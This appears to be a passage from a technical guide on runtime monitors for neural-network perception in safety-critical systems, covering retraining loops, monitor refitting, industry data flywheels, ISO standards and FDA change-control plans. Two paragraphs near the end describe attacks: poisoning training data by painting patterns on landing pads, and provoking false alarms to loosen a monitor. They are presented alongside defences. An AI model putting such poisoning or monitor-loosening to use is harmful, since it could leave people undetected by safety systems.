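The distance monitor's alarms were the most reliable on every dataset except traffic signs. On those four datasets it also needed the fewest labels, because it requested them less often as it adapted. However, random alarms were right up to half the time, since so much of the stream came from unknown classes. In ordinary operation, a much smaller share of alarms would probably be right. The table also leaves out errors the monitors missed.

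The retrained copies learned most of the new classes, but some learned them poorly. The CIFAR-10 copy classified only 54% of test images correctly. Kueffner and colleagues intend the copy to run alongside the deployed network and help the monitor, not to replace the network, so developers who want a new release still have to train and test one properly.

The method also assumes that someone can label any image immediately and correctly. Labelling in batches would only delay the adaptation, but Kueffner and colleagues note that in fields such as medical imaging, no one may know the correct label.

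### Narrowing or widening the operating limits

Sometimes the best remedy is to change the ODD rather than the model or the monitor's score. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, recommend retraining only when a gap in the model's abilities is a severe enough risk and developers have no more effective way to deal with it. They argue that people's descriptions of operating conditions do not match the conditions that are difficult for a network. In one of their examples, a network mistook street art on a building for a bus. They propose examining the model to find the domain in which it actually works, though they are unsure how feasible this is.

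If developers find from the air taxi's records that the detector misses people mainly between 45 and 50 m, they can lower its upper height limit from 50 to 45 m. This requires no new training data, but the system will reject more outputs, and the aircraft will have less height in which to search the pad before it reaches the detector's lower limit of 20 m.

Widening the limits takes more evidence. To find out whether the detector works up to 60 m, the system can run it between 50 and 60 m and record its output without using it. The ODD monitor rejects everything in that range, so a random sample of the rejections is also a random sample of the detector's output there. If people check one image from each of 300 independent flights and find no errors, the 3/n rule puts the error rate below about 1%. They then have to add the new range to the requirements, the monitor's rules and the description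 of the training data.

### Refitting the monitor

A monitor that reads activations fits only one set of weights. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.4 on a familiar image, and the monitor's box for it runs from 0.30 to 0.52. If retraining doubled every weight leading into the neuron and halved every weight leading out, a ReLU network's outputs would stay exactly the same. But the activation would be 0.8, so the old monitor would reject the image. Retraining changes many weights at once, so it can make some boxes too tight and others too loose.

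Kueffner and colleagues observed such movement when they retrained networks to make them easier to monitor. They combined two training goals:

L = αβL_d + (1 − α)L_N

L_N is the usual classification loss, and L_d is the distance from an image's activations to the nearest cluster of its correct class. The factor β brings the two losses to a similar size, and α gives more weight to classification when accuracy drops. This training was meant to pack familiar activations closely together so that unfamiliar ones would stand out. With it, the traffic-sign system learned 42 classes, up from 37, and the share of correct alarms stayed at 67%.

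To help training settle, the team stopped updating the monitor halfway through. In an example with digits, the network's activations kept drawing closer together until several of the monitor's boxes were empty. The old monitor would still have accepted any input whose activations fell inside those boxes, so the final network needed a new monitor.

Refitting the monitor can take longer than retraining the network, even before developers reset the threshold and repeat the tests. On CIFAR-10, retraining took about four minutes, while refitting took 41 minutes on average, mainly because the method used to simplify the activations was slow.

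A monitor that checks only the input depends on the training data but not on the model's weights. If developers add hazy images to the training set but keep the old limits, the monitor will still reject haze that the model has now learned to handle.

Adding rejected cases to the training data also means that developers can no longer use them to test how the monitor handles unfamiliar inputs. Once the detector has trained on umbrellas, for example, umbrellas are no longer unfamiliar. The National Academies call collecting novel inputs paradoxical, because developers usually want to train on the ones they collect. Developers can still test with umbrellas by training a second copy of the model without them, building its monitor in the same way and checking whether that monitor rejects images of umbrellas.

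### Data loops in industry

*WeVisOne-VL* (Liang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes Tencent's development loop for a model that finds objects in images from written descriptions. The dataset has more than 100 million images and about 3.6 billion boxes around objects. After each round of training, the team groups the model's errors by features such as object type, size and whether something hides part of the object. They then remove duplicates and pick representative cases for people to review.

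Reviewers first decide whether the model or the label is wrong, and they do not change a label just because the model disagrees with it. If the model missed an object, the team looks for more images like that one. If the model found something that was not there, the case becomes a negative example, in which the described object is absent. Before using it, reviewers check the whole image, since changing "red car" to "blue car" in the description does not guarantee that the image has no blue car. Each release of the dataset records which version of the model exposed each error.

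Tencent reported all of this itself. The figures give the size of the dataset but don't show how much the loop improved the model. The errors came from training rounds rather than from a safety monitor in operation.

The loops in driving are larger, but outsiders know less about them. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that Tesla's loop draws on over 9 billion miles of supervised driving and Waymo's on over 100 million autonomous miles. At Waymo, a model flags poor driving, and the company uses those cases for further training in a simulator. These figures are second-hand, and miles driven do not show how many failures the companies corrected. *Mcity Data Engine* (2025), which offers an open-source alternative, lists Tesla's and Cruise's loops as proprietary.

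Teams without a fleet can create the missing cases. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes inserting objects such as a hidden pedestrian into reconstructions of real streets. After each round of training, the team tests the driving model again and generates more data for the conditions in which it still fails. On a full-size vehicle, the retrained model passed a hidden pedestrian safely in four of five attempts, compared with one of five before retraining. With so few attempts, a gap at least this large in favour of the retrained model would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally good.

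*Physical AI* (2026) observes that such loops have worked best where success is easy to detect. A robot can sense whether it is holding an object, so it can label its own attempts. A person detector has no comparable signal, so people have to label its rejected cases.

### How the loop can go wrong

Training only on rejected cases distorts the model's estimate of how common each kind of object is. Suppose people appear in 5% of all images but in 60% of rejected ones, and an image contains an unclear shape that is twice as common in images with a person as in images without one. With the true proportions, the probability that the shape is a person is about 10%. A detector trained only on rejected cases would estimate 75% and report people on many empty pads. To prevent this, developers can mix in the old training data and a random sample of accepted cases. They can check the new model by comparing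 its error rate with the old model's on another random sample of all inputs. Active monitoring lacks this check because it measures accuracy in operation only on images that the monitor rejected.

A loop built on rejections also never corrects the errors the monitor accepts. *AdaptAV* (2026) proposes running a larger model in the cloud on a vehicle's images to find the vehicle's errors. This could catch some of the accepted errors, but people would have to check a sample of the larger model's answers, or its mistakes would become training labels.

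A new model can look better than it is if images of the same scene appear in both the training and test data. If developers assign images individually at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing, an episode of 15 images has a 96% chance of ending up in both sets. The runway test avoided this by splitting the data by site, but when recorded cases are used to develop later releases, the split also has to be maintained across those releases. Liang and colleagues keep an image, its near-copies and all records derived from it in the same part of the data across updates. Developers can check for leaks by searching the training set for the closest match to each test image.

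A network can also lose old abilities as it learns new ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Lukina and colleagues keep a sample of the old training data to limit it, and *CorrectAD* (2025) retrains a driving model on old and new data together. Developers can check for forgetting with a fixed set of cases that they never use for training or for setting thresholds. *Physical AI* describes a rule that keeps a new model only if it outperforms the old one, but a better average can hide new errors. A new model that is wrong on 400 of 10,000 fixed cases looks better than an old one that is wrong on 500, but it may still fail on 150 cases that the old one got right. Developers need to look at those cases before release.

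Some cases have no reliable label. In the air-taxi log, 30 of the 70 episodes with a dirty lens might be so blurred that nobody can tell whether someone was on the pad. Liang and colleagues sensibly exclude unresolved cases from training, because a guess could teach the model something false. But the cases should stay in the statistics. Suppose the detector was wrong in 50 of the 180 episodes and right in 100. A third of the resolved rejections caught an error, but the share among all 180 could be anywhere from 28% to 44%. Developers should report this range and can add a second sensor at sites where many cases remain unresolved.

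An attacker who knows that rejected images become training data can plant some. They could, for example, paint an unusual pattern on several empty pads. The monitor rejects the images, people correctly label them "nobody there", and the retrained detector may learn that the pattern means an empty pad. It could then miss a person standing on it. Hash codes do not detect this attack, because the log accurately records the scene that the attacker altered. Developers can limit how many training cases come from any one place or period and look for details that recur within a group. To test a suspicious detail, they can add it to images that contain people and check whether the detector still finds the people.

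An attacker could also provoke false alarms to loosen the monitor. For a class with 6,000 stored images and clusters that stay where they are, the threshold rule in active monitoring would raise the threshold from 1 to about 1.8 after 30 adjustments for false alarms at a distance of 2. The rule never lowers the threshold. Developers should therefore limit how much it can change between reviews and check whether the monitor, with each new threshold, still catches errors it caught before.

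### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera system cannot cope with glare. It classifies scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous, and one of its aims is to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios. If umbrellas make a car's detector miss pedestrians, that scenario is unknown until someone finds it in the log. It remains hazardous until a new version handles umbrellas or the car avoids relying on the detector when it sees an umbrella. Developers cannot tell from the log how many unknown scenarios remain.

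ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI components, including how to manage datasets, test models and keep them safe in operation. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) combines both standards with ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, in a single development process. After release, developers monitor the model and watch for distribution shift. They must reassess their safety assumptions after any update to the model or the system's configuration, so they need to be able to trace each assumption to the decision that relied on it.

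Each country's vehicle law determines whether an updated car needs new approval. Neither standard can waive that approval, because standards do not grant it.

### Change plans approved in advance

A manufacturer can describe planned changes to a medical device in a *predetermined change control plan*, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The current recommendations are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

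A plan has three parts: a list of the specific changes, a description of how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. It must also state in advance the results a new version has to achieve. FDA recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from other sites.

For a device that predicts sepsis in adults from patient records, a plan might be treated as follows:

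| Change | Can a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new records of the same type from adult patients | Yes |
| Accepting the same measurements from another make of equipment | Yes |
| A version retrained for adults over 80, using more data on them | Possibly |
| Use on children | Generally not |
| Predicting a different disease | No, because the intended use changes |

A manufacturer that expects to reset the monitor's threshold after each retraining should list that too if the change could significantly affect safety. Plans can include updates that software makes automatically, but FDA regards these as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them.

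If a retrained model misses the targets in the plan, the manufacturer cannot release it under that plan. Releasing it anyway would deviate from the plan, which would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could seize it. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, as will most changes to the plan itself.
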